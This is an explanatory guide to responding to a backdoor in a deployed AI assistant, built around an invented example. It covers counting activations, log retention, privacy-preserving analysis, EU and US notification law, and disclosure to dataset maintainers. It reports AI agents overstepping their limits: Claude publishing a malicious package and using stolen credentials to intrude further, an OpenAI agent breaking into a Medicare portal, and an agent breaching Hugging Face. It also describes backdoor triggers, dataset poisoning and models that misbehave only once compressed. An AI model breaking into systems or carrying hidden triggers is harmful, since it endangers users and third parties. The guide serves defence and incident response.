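To measure how many activations the search missed within the logs it did cover, the company can run two searches that work in different ways, one for the trigger and one for the flaw in the answers. If the searches miss activations independently, then

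total activations ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose the trigger search finds 1,680 activations, the flaw search finds 1,400, and 1,050 appear in both lists. The estimated total is 1,680 × 1,400 / 1,050 = 2,240 activations, and the two searches together found 2,030 of them. If both searches tend to miss the same unusual cases, the true total is higher.

### When the company knows only the behaviour

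If the company does not know the trigger, it can run a classifier, a program that flags answers containing the flaw, on every answer in the window. Suppose the classifier flags 90 percent of the flawed answers and 0.1 percent of the clean ones. In the terms of medical statistics, its sensitivity is 90 percent, and its specificity, the share of clean answers it does not flag, is 99.9 percent.

The classifier flags 2,016 of the 2,240 real activations and about 280,000 clean answers, for a total of about 282,000 flags. The share of flags that are real is the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula, in which prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive:

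positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Here, only 0.7 percent of the 282,000 flags are correct. If the company notified every flagged user, it would be acting almost entirely on false alarms.

### Why the standard correction fails for rare events

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the usual correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

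true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula follows because the flags are a mix of real cases that the test caught and clean cases that it flagged by mistake. In the invented example, the flagged share is 0.100719 percent. With the exact sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a true share of 0.0008 percent, or 2,240 activations.

The company would never know the specificity that precisely. If it assumed a false-positive rate of 0.099 percent instead of 0.1, the formula would give about 5,350 activations, and at 0.101 percent it would give about −870. Edwards and colleagues explain that impossible negative values like this mean the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the observed share.

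The uncertainty depends on how many clean answers the company used to measure the false-positive rate. With 100,000 of them, the standard error is about 31,000 activations, nearly 14 times the number the company is trying to estimate. To reduce the standard error to 500, the company would need about 390 million clean answers, more than the whole window contains.

Even for a much more common condition, the correction can leave a wide range of plausible values. Edwards and colleagues applied it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 of whom had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3 to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The test's specificity was uncertain because the study that measured its accuracy had included only 32 people without HIV.

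The classifier's measured accuracy also has to apply to the data being searched. A classifier that the company tested on short programming exercises may raise more false alarms on real projects. The best comparison is real traffic from the 14 days before the compromised version went live, if the earlier version was clean. With the same number of requests, that period would produce about 280,000 flags, and the extra 2,000 or so in the exposure window would stand out from chance variation (standard error about 750). But a change in the mix of requests that raised the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.101 percent would by itself add 2,800 flags.

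### Checking the flags instead of correcting the total

A better approach is to check the flagged answers themselves. Suppose authorised reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flags and find seven real activations. The 95 percent confidence interval for that count runs from about 3 to 14. Scaling this interval up to 282,000 flags and dividing by the sensitivity of 90 percent gives roughly 900 to 4,500 activations. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on the false-positive rate.

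The company can narrow down the 282,000 flagged requests, about as many as the service handles in 40 minutes, by replaying them all on both the compromised version and a clean one. A request is much more likely to have activated the backdoor if the flaw appears only in the compromised version's answer. If this check keeps 95 percent of the real cases and wrongly passes one false alarm in 1,000, about 1,915 real cases and 280 false ones remain, so 87 percent of the remaining flags are real.

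These cases may also reveal the trigger. The company can look for text that appears in most of them but rarely in other requests, and confirm it with matched prompts as before. It can then search the logs for the trigger and find some of the activations that the classifier missed.

### When the company knows neither

An operator may suspect a backdoor without having received any complaints, for example because a comparison of the weights shows tampering. The invented company could be in the same position if it suspects that the same attacker planted a second backdoor. With nothing specific to search for, it can only take a random sample of requests and look for anything suspicious, such as answers that differ sharply between the compromised version and a clean one.

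Finding no activations in a sample sets an upper limit on how common they can be. If activations make up a share p of requests, the chance that a sample of n requests contains none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If activations were more common than 3/n, at least 95 percent of samples of this size would contain one or more.

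If the company examines 300,000 requests and finds no activations, the upper limit on the activation rate is one in 100,000, so the window could still contain up to 2,800 activations. To lower that maximum to 28, the company would have to examine 30 million requests. The same maximums apply to the number of affected users, because there cannot be more affected users than activations.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every activation they see. If they recognise only a share s, the limit becomes 3/(n × s):

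| Requests examined, none suspicious | Every activation recognised | Half recognised | One in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 2,800 | 5,600 | 28,000 |
| 30 million | 28 | 56 | 280 |

The weak point is s, because nobody can measure how well reviewers recognise a behaviour that nobody has identified. The company can plant known examples in the sample and count how many the reviewers find, but a subtle backdoor may be harder to spot than the planted examples. If reviewers cannot recognise the behaviour at all, s is zero, and even a review of all 280 million requests would not put an upper limit on the number affected.

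A sample of this kind could easily miss the backdoor in the example. With 2,240 activations in the window, 300,000 random requests would contain 2.4 activations on average, with about a 9 percent chance of containing none. In their audit, Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003 percent of ChatGPT traffic. The invented backdoor activates in 0.0008 percent of requests, roughly a quarter of that rate.

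Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure which happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest stratified sampling, which means sampling more heavily where problems are likely and correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a tenth of the company's requests, or 28 million, involve code. If the company takes all 300,000 samples from these and finds no activations, the limit for coding requests is 280 activations instead of 2,800, but the sample gives no information about the other 252 million requests. The company could instead examine one coding request in 100 and one other request in 10,000. Each activation found among the coding requests would count as 100, and each one found elsewhere as 10,000.

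### Missing logs

All these methods need the text of the conversations, and providers delete much of it. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for its API. Both companies make exceptions, including for legal requirements. OpenAI also makes an exception for data that it reasonably needs to protect others from harm, which might apply to a backdoor.

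If the invented company also deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers the backdoor after 14 days, it has 16 days before the first relevant logs disappear. If it had discovered the backdoor after 45 days, a third of those logs would already be gone.

Deletion also affects some groups of users more than others. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for up to five years if users allow it to train on them. Old logs therefore come disproportionately from people who gave that permission, who may use the assistant differently from those who refused.

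Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts or answers. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, but a classifier built to detect misuse is unlikely to flag a subtle security flaw. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across several interactions while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only a limited signal, such as the category and severity of an alert. A provider would need the customer's cooperation to search such conversations for a backdoor trigger.

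By contrast, from 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for the company's most capable models, even for customers who otherwise have zero retention. But when customers use these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the data stays with the cloud provider. An operator that sells through partner clouds may therefore have to ask each of them to run the search and return the results.

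If the text of requests is no longer available, billing records may still show how many requests each customer sent and when. These records cannot show who encountered the trigger, but they show how much traffic the search could not cover.

### Reporting a range

Suppose the company can search 75 percent of its requests, or 210 million, and finds 1,680 activations in 900 accounts. The remaining 70 million requests came from business customers with zero retention. The total depends on what the company assumes about them:

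| Activation rate in the missing traffic | Activations | Affected accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,680 | 900 |
| Same as in the logs | 2,240 | 1,200 |
| Three times as high | 3,360 | 1,800 |

The last two rows also assume that activations are spread across business accounts the same way as across other accounts. If business customers write more code, the last row may be the most realistic. The true number could still be higher, because the logs contain no information about the rate in the missing traffic.

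The company could report that it found 900 affected accounts in the 75 percent of traffic it could search, and estimates 1,200 to 1,800 in total, depending on how often business customers encountered the trigger. It should add the date of the estimate, the trigger variants it searched for and the share of activations its search probably missed. It should not call this range a 95 percent confidence interval, because such an interval covers chance variation in a sample, and most of the uncertainty here comes from an assumption about traffic that nobody can inspect.

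A business account may also belong to another company that has built the assistant into its own product. The invented company should report these accounts separately, because one affected account could represent thousands of people it has never heard of.

### The privacy cost of searching conversations

To find 2,240 activations, the company has to search the conversations of 5 million people, nearly all of them unaffected. Some will have written about their health, their employer or their family. The known-trigger method intrudes least, because nobody has to read the text. Reviewers who read 1,000 flagged answers see about 993 conversations in which the backdoor never activated. A random sample is worse, since almost everything the reviewers read is irrelevant.

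A company can limit the intrusion on users' privacy by restricting and logging access to their conversations, as Anthropic does with the data it retains from its most capable models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only in particular circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm, and the company records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

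### Analysing conversations without reading them

Providers have also built tools that report patterns in conversations without showing the text to staff. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the one that Anthropic uses. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and uses these to group similar summaries. Another model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A final check removes any description that still contains private information.

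The researchers tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94 percent of them to the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the invented company could process all 280 million requests for about $137,000 at that price.

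Clio would still be a poor way to count affected users. An accuracy of 94 percent is good enough for estimating how many people ask about programming, but not for an event that happens once in 125,000 requests. Clio's minimum group size can also remove the rare cases the company is looking for. Anthropic says that Clio reports only broad patterns and never analyses a specific individual, so it could not produce a list of people to notify. The published analysis also left out business customers.

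Clio could be more useful after a classifier has narrowed the search. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it to find where its safety classifiers flag too much or too little. Running a similar tool on the invented company's 282,000 flagged answers would cost about $138. The 2,016 real activations might form a visible group, for example around one programming library, which would help the company find the trigger. It could then do the counting with an ordinary log search.

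Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR use it to study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The teams wrote questions, a model answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only the final categories and percentages. The results were sensitive to how the questions were worded, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions that worked well on a public set of chats produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. A company that used such a tool to find out whether answers contained a certain flaw would face the same problem, so it would need to test its question on examples it is allowed to read.

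In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) questioned Clio's privacy protection. They attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations to the data, and recovered the medical history in up to 65 percent of the artificial patient chats they targeted. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The attacker had to already know the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and fewer chats were vulnerable when Clio analysed more conversations.

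Anthropic acknowledged the risk from attacks of this type, questioned how feasible this one would be in practice, and said it was exploring further protections. Imperial College London later audited the data from the pilot, and according to Anthropic its testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues do not think the audit rules out their attack, because it did not consider outsiders who add conversations to expose someone else's. They tested the attack only on a copy of the tool with artificial patients, so they have not shown that anyone has extracted real users' data. Still, a company dealing with an active attacker has good reason to keep the output of such a tool internal, because the attack works only if the attacker can see the results.

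### From activations to harm

The number of affected users can differ from the number of people harmed. In one incident that Anthropic found, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic describes the consequences for one of these systems, which belonged to a security company. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. The incident did not involve a backdoor, but it shows why a company has to follow up each backdoor activation separately.

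It also shows why the company can't rely on complaints. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion. People who received flawed code from the invented assistant may not know anything is wrong either.

What the company should check depends on what the backdoor did:

| Hidden behaviour | How to find out whether it caused harm |
|---|---|
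| Security flaws in code | Ask users whether they kept the code; scan the projects where they used it; look for signs that someone exploited the flaw |
| Sending conversations or credentials to an attacker | Check network records to see whether the data left; look for later use of the stolen credentials |
| Harmful commands by an agent | Compare files, accounts and scheduled tasks on the machine with an earlier backup |
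| Biased recommendations | Compare the choices of affected users with those of similar users who got normal answers |
| Refusals or gibberish | Review support requests for lost work or missed deadlines |

The company can estimate the harm from the flawed code step by step. Suppose 2,240 people each received one flawed answer. If a quarter of them kept the code (560 people), a fifth of those put it on a live website (112 sites), and intruders exploited one in 20 of those sites, there would be about six break-ins. All three proportions are invented, and the final figure is very sensitive to them. If half the users kept the code and half of those put it online, there would be 560 vulnerable websites and about 28 break-ins.

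The company can estimate the real proportions by contacting a random sample of affected users. If 60 of 300 say they put the code online, the estimate is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 16 to 25 percent. People who had a problem may be more likely to reply, or less likely if they are embarrassed, so the company should also report how many did not answer. It can check some answers by scanning the websites for the flaw, with their owners' permission.

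Even a complete survey would miss the customers of those websites. Only a website's owner can find out whether an intruder took their details.

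## Legal texts and incident notices: telling users and authorities

The invented company, which has users in the European Union, California and New York, has found 900 affected accounts and estimates the real number is between 1,200 and 1,800. Some legal deadlines run from the moment the company learns of the problem, so they would expire long before it finished counting. Its reporting duties depend mostly on what the backdoor did. Data protection law applies as soon as conversations leak, but most AI-specific laws apply only after serious harm.

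### What starts each clock

| Rule and start date | Who must tell whom | What starts the clock | Time limit | Does a backdoor with no proven harm qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (2018) | Controller tells the data protection authority | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours where feasible | Yes, if personal data leaked, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR, Article 34 (2018) | Controller tells the people concerned | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay | Yes, if the high risk is likely |
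| EU AI Act, Article 55 (August 2025) | Maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk tells the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach under the code |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system tells a national authority or the AI Office | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
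| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (11 September 2026) | Manufacturer tells the national cybersecurity team, the EU agency ENISA and users | Awareness of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Yes, if it could cause serious damage |
| California's SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Frontier developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost never |
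| New York's RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Frontier developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services | Learning of a critical safety incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours | Almost never |

### Leaked conversations under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of security that lead to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A disclosure counts even without proof that anyone misused the data, but it must have actually happened. A backdoor that could have sent conversations to an outsider but never activated would not count.

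The 72-hour deadline falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022* that a controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The board allows a short investigation before that point, but expects the controller to start it promptly.

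The company is the controller for consumer accounts, but it usually acts as a processor for business customers, which means it handles data on their behalf. It must tell these customers without undue delay, and each customer's 72-hour deadline starts when the company informs it. A customer with a zero-retention agreement may hold the only logs, so the company should offer to help search them.

The report to the authority should give the approximate number of people and records affected where possible, the likely consequences and the company's response. The company can supply these details in phases, so it can report 900 accounts now and correct the figure later.

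If the leak is likely to put people at high risk, Article 34 requires the company to tell them directly and in plain language. Leaked conversations about someone's health or finances would often pose such a risk. If individual messages would take disproportionate effort, the company can make a public announcement instead, provided it informs people equally well.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to cause high risk. The AI Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, is separate and did not amend the GDPR, so the company should plan for 72 hours unless the Commission's proposal takes effect.

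### Why the AI Act requires actual harm

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out what the Act means by a serious incident. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
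- serious harm to property or the environment

One of the draft's examples of indirect harm is a system that misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis. The invented backdoor could also cause harm indirectly if a programmer put the flawed code online and an intruder used it to destroy a customer's records. But the draft treats damage to property as serious only if it leaves the property unusable for its purpose and costs more than 5 percent of the purchase price. It also counts an infringement of fundamental rights only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale, and a leak affecting 1,200 people might be too small.

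A backdoor that has harmed nobody is therefore not a serious incident under the Act. The OECD, whose reporting framework the Commission tries to follow, uses the term "AI hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The *Article 73* page on EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website about the law, gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules that define high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems on the market before the date that applies to them come under the rules only if their design later changes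 significantly.

A general assistant does not become high-risk just because it writes code, so the invented company would probably have no duty under Article 73. A customer that had built a recruitment tool on the assistant might have that duty from December 2027.

Providers that Article 73 does cover have at most 15 days to report. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, they must report immediately once they establish a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They may send an incomplete report first. Reports normally go to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will receive them instead when one company makes both the model and the system, with some exceptions.

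Article 73 also affects the order of steps in a rollback. After reporting an incident, a provider must inform the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the changes to consider. The restriction may not apply to a rollback that stops harm, because that is corrective action, which the same article requires. A provider can avoid this uncertainty by copying the evidence, sending a short initial report and then rolling back.

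### Makers of the most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, makers of such models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

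Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so if the fault is in the base model, any duty under Article 55 would fall on the base model's maker. That maker may not know about the fault until the invented company contacts it.

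A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds fixed deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, even if they only reasonably suspect that a model caused it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 55 of the Act contains no number of days, although BCLP attributes the five-day deadline to the Act. An intruder's edit of the weights could count as a serious cybersecurity breach before anyone has proved harm.

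Signatories also have to keep records before an incident happens. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the information that points to an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of it. The invented company would have the same problem because it deletes conversation logs after 30 days.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers a hosted model

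The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", including software supplied commercially in the EU. Most of its requirements start on 11 December 2027, but its reporting rules apply earlier.

The Act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website. It covers remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If the invented company offers a phone app that sends questions to its model, the app is a product and the hosted model is probably part of that product. If the company offers the assistant only through a website, it may instead have duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which has its own 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines.

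Under Article 14, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission. An incident counts as severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could introduce malicious code into the product or a user's systems. An incident can therefore count as severe without proof of damage. The Act does not mention behaviour planted in a model's weights, so applying it to a backdoor requires interpretation. Both versions of the invented backdoor fit the description of a severe incident fairly well.

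The company would have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. It would also have to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The other laws in the table would not clearly require the company to notify anyone who received insecure code.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. An unauthorised change to such a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Critical safety incidents also include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion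 in damage, from a single incident.

The RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows these definitions but has a shorter deadline. Even a developer large enough to be covered by both laws would rarely have to report a backdoor that leaked conversations or wrote insecure code. The invented company did not train its base model, so it is unlikely to fall under either law.

California's separate data-breach law could still apply if the leaked conversations linked people's names to certain kinds of information, such as medical details.

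### The two versions of the invented backdoor

Suppose the assistant has a phone app, and a matched-prompt test confirms the backdoor at 9:00 on a Monday. In the leak version, network records show at 15:00 on Tuesday that conversations reached an outside address.

| Time | Backdoor inserts insecure code | Backdoor sends conversations to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Cyber Resilience Act clock starts | Cyber Resilience Act clock starts |
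| Tuesday 9:00 | Early warning due | Early warning due |
| Tuesday 15:00 | | GDPR clock starts, at the latest |
| Thursday 9:00 | Incident notification due | Incident notification due |
| Friday 15:00 | | Report to the data protection authority due |

The company could argue that it became aware of a data breach only on Tuesday, when it saw that data had left. A regulator might decide it was Monday, because the test had already shown what the live version did and the company had complaints from users. It would be safer to report by 9:00 on Thursday, when the other notification is due.

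In the insecure-code version, the company has not disclosed anyone's personal data, so the GDPR's 72-hour notification deadline does not apply. It does apply if the intruder who edited the weights could also read stored conversations. A customer whose website is broken into through the flawed code may have its own 72-hour deadline, and may discover the break-in only because the company told it about the flaw.

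None of these deadlines leaves time for a careful count of affected users. The company should record when it learned each fact and who decided whether the incident was reportable, since the authorities may later dispute when the company became aware of it.

### Telling every exposed user or only those found affected

The company can tell either all 5 million exposed people or only the holders of the 900 accounts in which it found an activation.

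Missing logs are a strong reason to tell everyone, because another 300 to 900 accounts in the unsearched traffic may have received flawed code, and no one knows which ones. Users can also check things that the company cannot, since a programmer knows which projects contain the assistant's code and can scan them even if the conversation no longer exists.

However, a general notice would reach about 2,800 to 4,200 people for every affected account, so at least 99.96 percent of recipients would be unaffected. Many have only asked the model for recipes, and some would spend hours looking for a problem they do not have. They might also take the next warning less seriously.

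Research on data breaches suggests that affected people often do little in response. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?*, used password data from 249 people, of whom 63 had accounts on breached sites. Only 33 percent of the 63 changed their passwords, and 13 percent did so within three months of the announcement. Some of the 63 may never have seen a notice. If affected users of the invented assistant responded at the same rate, about 800 of 1,200 would keep the flawed code.

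People seem more willing to act when a notice offers an easy step. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of US adults in which 62 percent of those who had received a notice said they accepted free credit monitoring. Only 11 percent said they stopped dealing with the company, which should reassure operators that fear losing customers. These figures are self-reported, and credit monitoring takes less effort than repairing code.

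None of these studies tested a notice about faulty AI answers, or whether an unnecessary warning makes people ignore the next one. The argument about ignored warnings is plausible but weaker than the argument about missing logs, because the company knows its logs are incomplete.

In the insecure-code version, the company can avoid much of the conflict by warning people according to what they used. Suppose 500,000 of the 5 million users asked for code during the exposure window. Warning only those users would cut recipients by 90 percent and still include nearly everyone who could have received the flaw. The 900 known accounts should get a specific message, and business customers whose text the company never stored should get one explaining why it cannot check whether they were affected. A public page is enough for everyone else.

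The leak version is harder to narrow down, because any conversation could have contained something private. People cannot take back a leaked conversation, though they can replace a password or access key they pasted into it. The company should write to everyone whose conversations it knows have leaked, and to users whose traffic it has not searched if the trigger could plausibly have appeared there.

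### What to put in the notice

Many breach notices are hard to use. Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 of them in *You 'Might' Be Affected*. The notices were long and required advanced reading skills. They often buried the recommended actions in long paragraphs and gave little guidance on which to take first. Many companies also played down or obscured the chance that the recipient was affected.

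A message to one of the 900 known accounts could be short:

> On 6 May our assistant gave you code with a security flaw that someone had deliberately planted in our model. The flaw is in the function that checks passwords, in your conversation "Login page". If you used this function, take it offline now and replace it with the corrected version below. We withdrew the model on 15 May. We do not know whether anyone has exploited the flaw in your code. You can reply to this message for help, and we will write again by 1 June.

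The conversation's date and title let the recipient find the code without searching through two weeks of work. In the message, the company puts the urgent action before the description of its own response, and admits what it does not know. If a recipient's logs are missing, the company should open instead with the dates of the exposure window and a description of the flaw that a programmer or a scanning tool can look for.

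The message leaves out the trigger to avoid helping attackers. The company should also show the notice inside the user's account, because criminals imitate breach notices and users have good reason to distrust an unexpected email about a security flaw. A warning in the old conversation would also reach people who ignored the email and returned later to copy the code.

### Hugging Face's notice of 16 July 2026

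The two 2026 notices described here show what an organisation can tell others while it still has questions to answer, though neither concerned a backdoor. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) in the same week that it detected an intruder in its production systems. An autonomous AI agent had used a malicious dataset to run code there and steal credentials. In the notice, the company said it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data.

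Hugging Face promised to contact any affected parties directly as required. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens, which let programs use an account, and to review recent activity. This advice was useful before anyone knew who was affected, because replacing a token is easy and does little harm if it is unnecessary. The company also reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its software packages were clean.

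The notice gave other organisations less help with checking their own systems. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the company had identified technical traces of the attack but not published them. A blog post also reaches only people who happen to read it. One reader asked in the comments whether there was a feed for future security notices.

In the first few days, the invented company could likewise ask everyone who received code during the exposure window to check it, and message affected users individually as its log search finds them.

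### OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to notify the Australian government about a breach by one of its agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November 2026. The agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June, Australian time. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 July, but the released documents support the June date. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

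OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 29 days later.

The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

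The email contained much of what the agency needed. It explained how the model had got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until they spoke to OpenAI's technical staff on 22 September. A phone call to the agency's security team on the first day could have saved much of this time.

Albanese complained about the delay and about how OpenAI had notified the government. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said such reports must be timely, complete and properly addressed, and that OpenAI's had failed on these points, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* ("Australia tightens control over AI after an OpenAI agent hacks a government portal"). OpenAI admitted fault at a hearing in October.

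By then OpenAI had introduced its own disclosure schedule. One of the released documents, an email from a minister's office, cites news reports that the company would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, those deadlines would have fallen on 20 and 28 August, about three weeks and two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

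## Disclosure standards and case reports: telling the upstream community

OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sat for almost a day and a half in an inbox for public tips. The invented company could lose time the same way when it warns the people who supplied its components. If its tests point to the dataset from the public hub, as in the earlier case, other operators have probably trained on it too, and their users may be receiving the same flawed code. The company would have to find those operators, give them evidence they can check, and decide how much to publish while copies of the poisoned data are still in use.

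### Who needs to know

The dataset's maintainers can delete the poisoned examples and, if the hub keeps a history of changes, see which account added them. Before writing to the maintainers, the company should search its own copy for the trigger so that it can list the affected rows. A maintainer can quickly check a list of 250 row numbers, but may not know where to start if told only that something is wrong among 100,000 examples.

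The company should also tell the base model's developer, even though that model passed the trigger test. The developer may have used the same dataset in a newer model, and the company's tests could have missed an attack such as BadBone. The hub can take the dataset down or attach a warning, and may be able to contact people who downloaded it while logged in.

People who publish fine-tuned or compressed copies of a model are easy to forget in disclosure. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that a large model fits on a smaller machine. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes trying a 125-billion-parameter Alibaba model in August through two compressed copies from Unsloth, of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ*, from yobo2u, is another compressed copy and comes with commands for running it as a service.

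Each publisher has to test its own copy, because compression can change what a model does. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once compressed.

Model hubs let uploaders declare which model theirs is based on, and the company can use those declarations as a contact list. The list will miss uploaders who declared nothing and anyone who keeps a private copy.

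### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Two international standards describe how a software maker should handle a reported flaw. ISO/IEC 29147 covers communication with outsiders, from receiving reports to publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the maker investigates and fixes the flaw in between. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the same process for everyone involved, including the finder. It comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that also acts as a go-between in difficult cases.

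All three documents were written with ordinary software in mind. Applied to the poisoned dataset, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The company finds a security contact for each recipient. A volunteer who maintains a dataset may have only a profile page, in which case the hub's security team can help.
2. It sends a private report and asks for an acknowledgement. If none arrives within a day, it telephones or tries another address.
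3. The maintainers reproduce the problem and work out which versions of the dataset contain it.
4. Everyone agrees on a fix and a publication date. Here the fix is a cleaned dataset, along with advice to retrain any model that used the old one.
5. The maintainers release the cleaned dataset and an advisory on the same day.
6. The company and the hub look for remaining copies and correct the advisory as they learn more.

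The parties can fail to agree at the fourth step, so finders usually set a deadline in advance. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, whether or not a fix exists, and may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. A backdoor belongs with the urgent cases because at least one attacker knew about it from the start.

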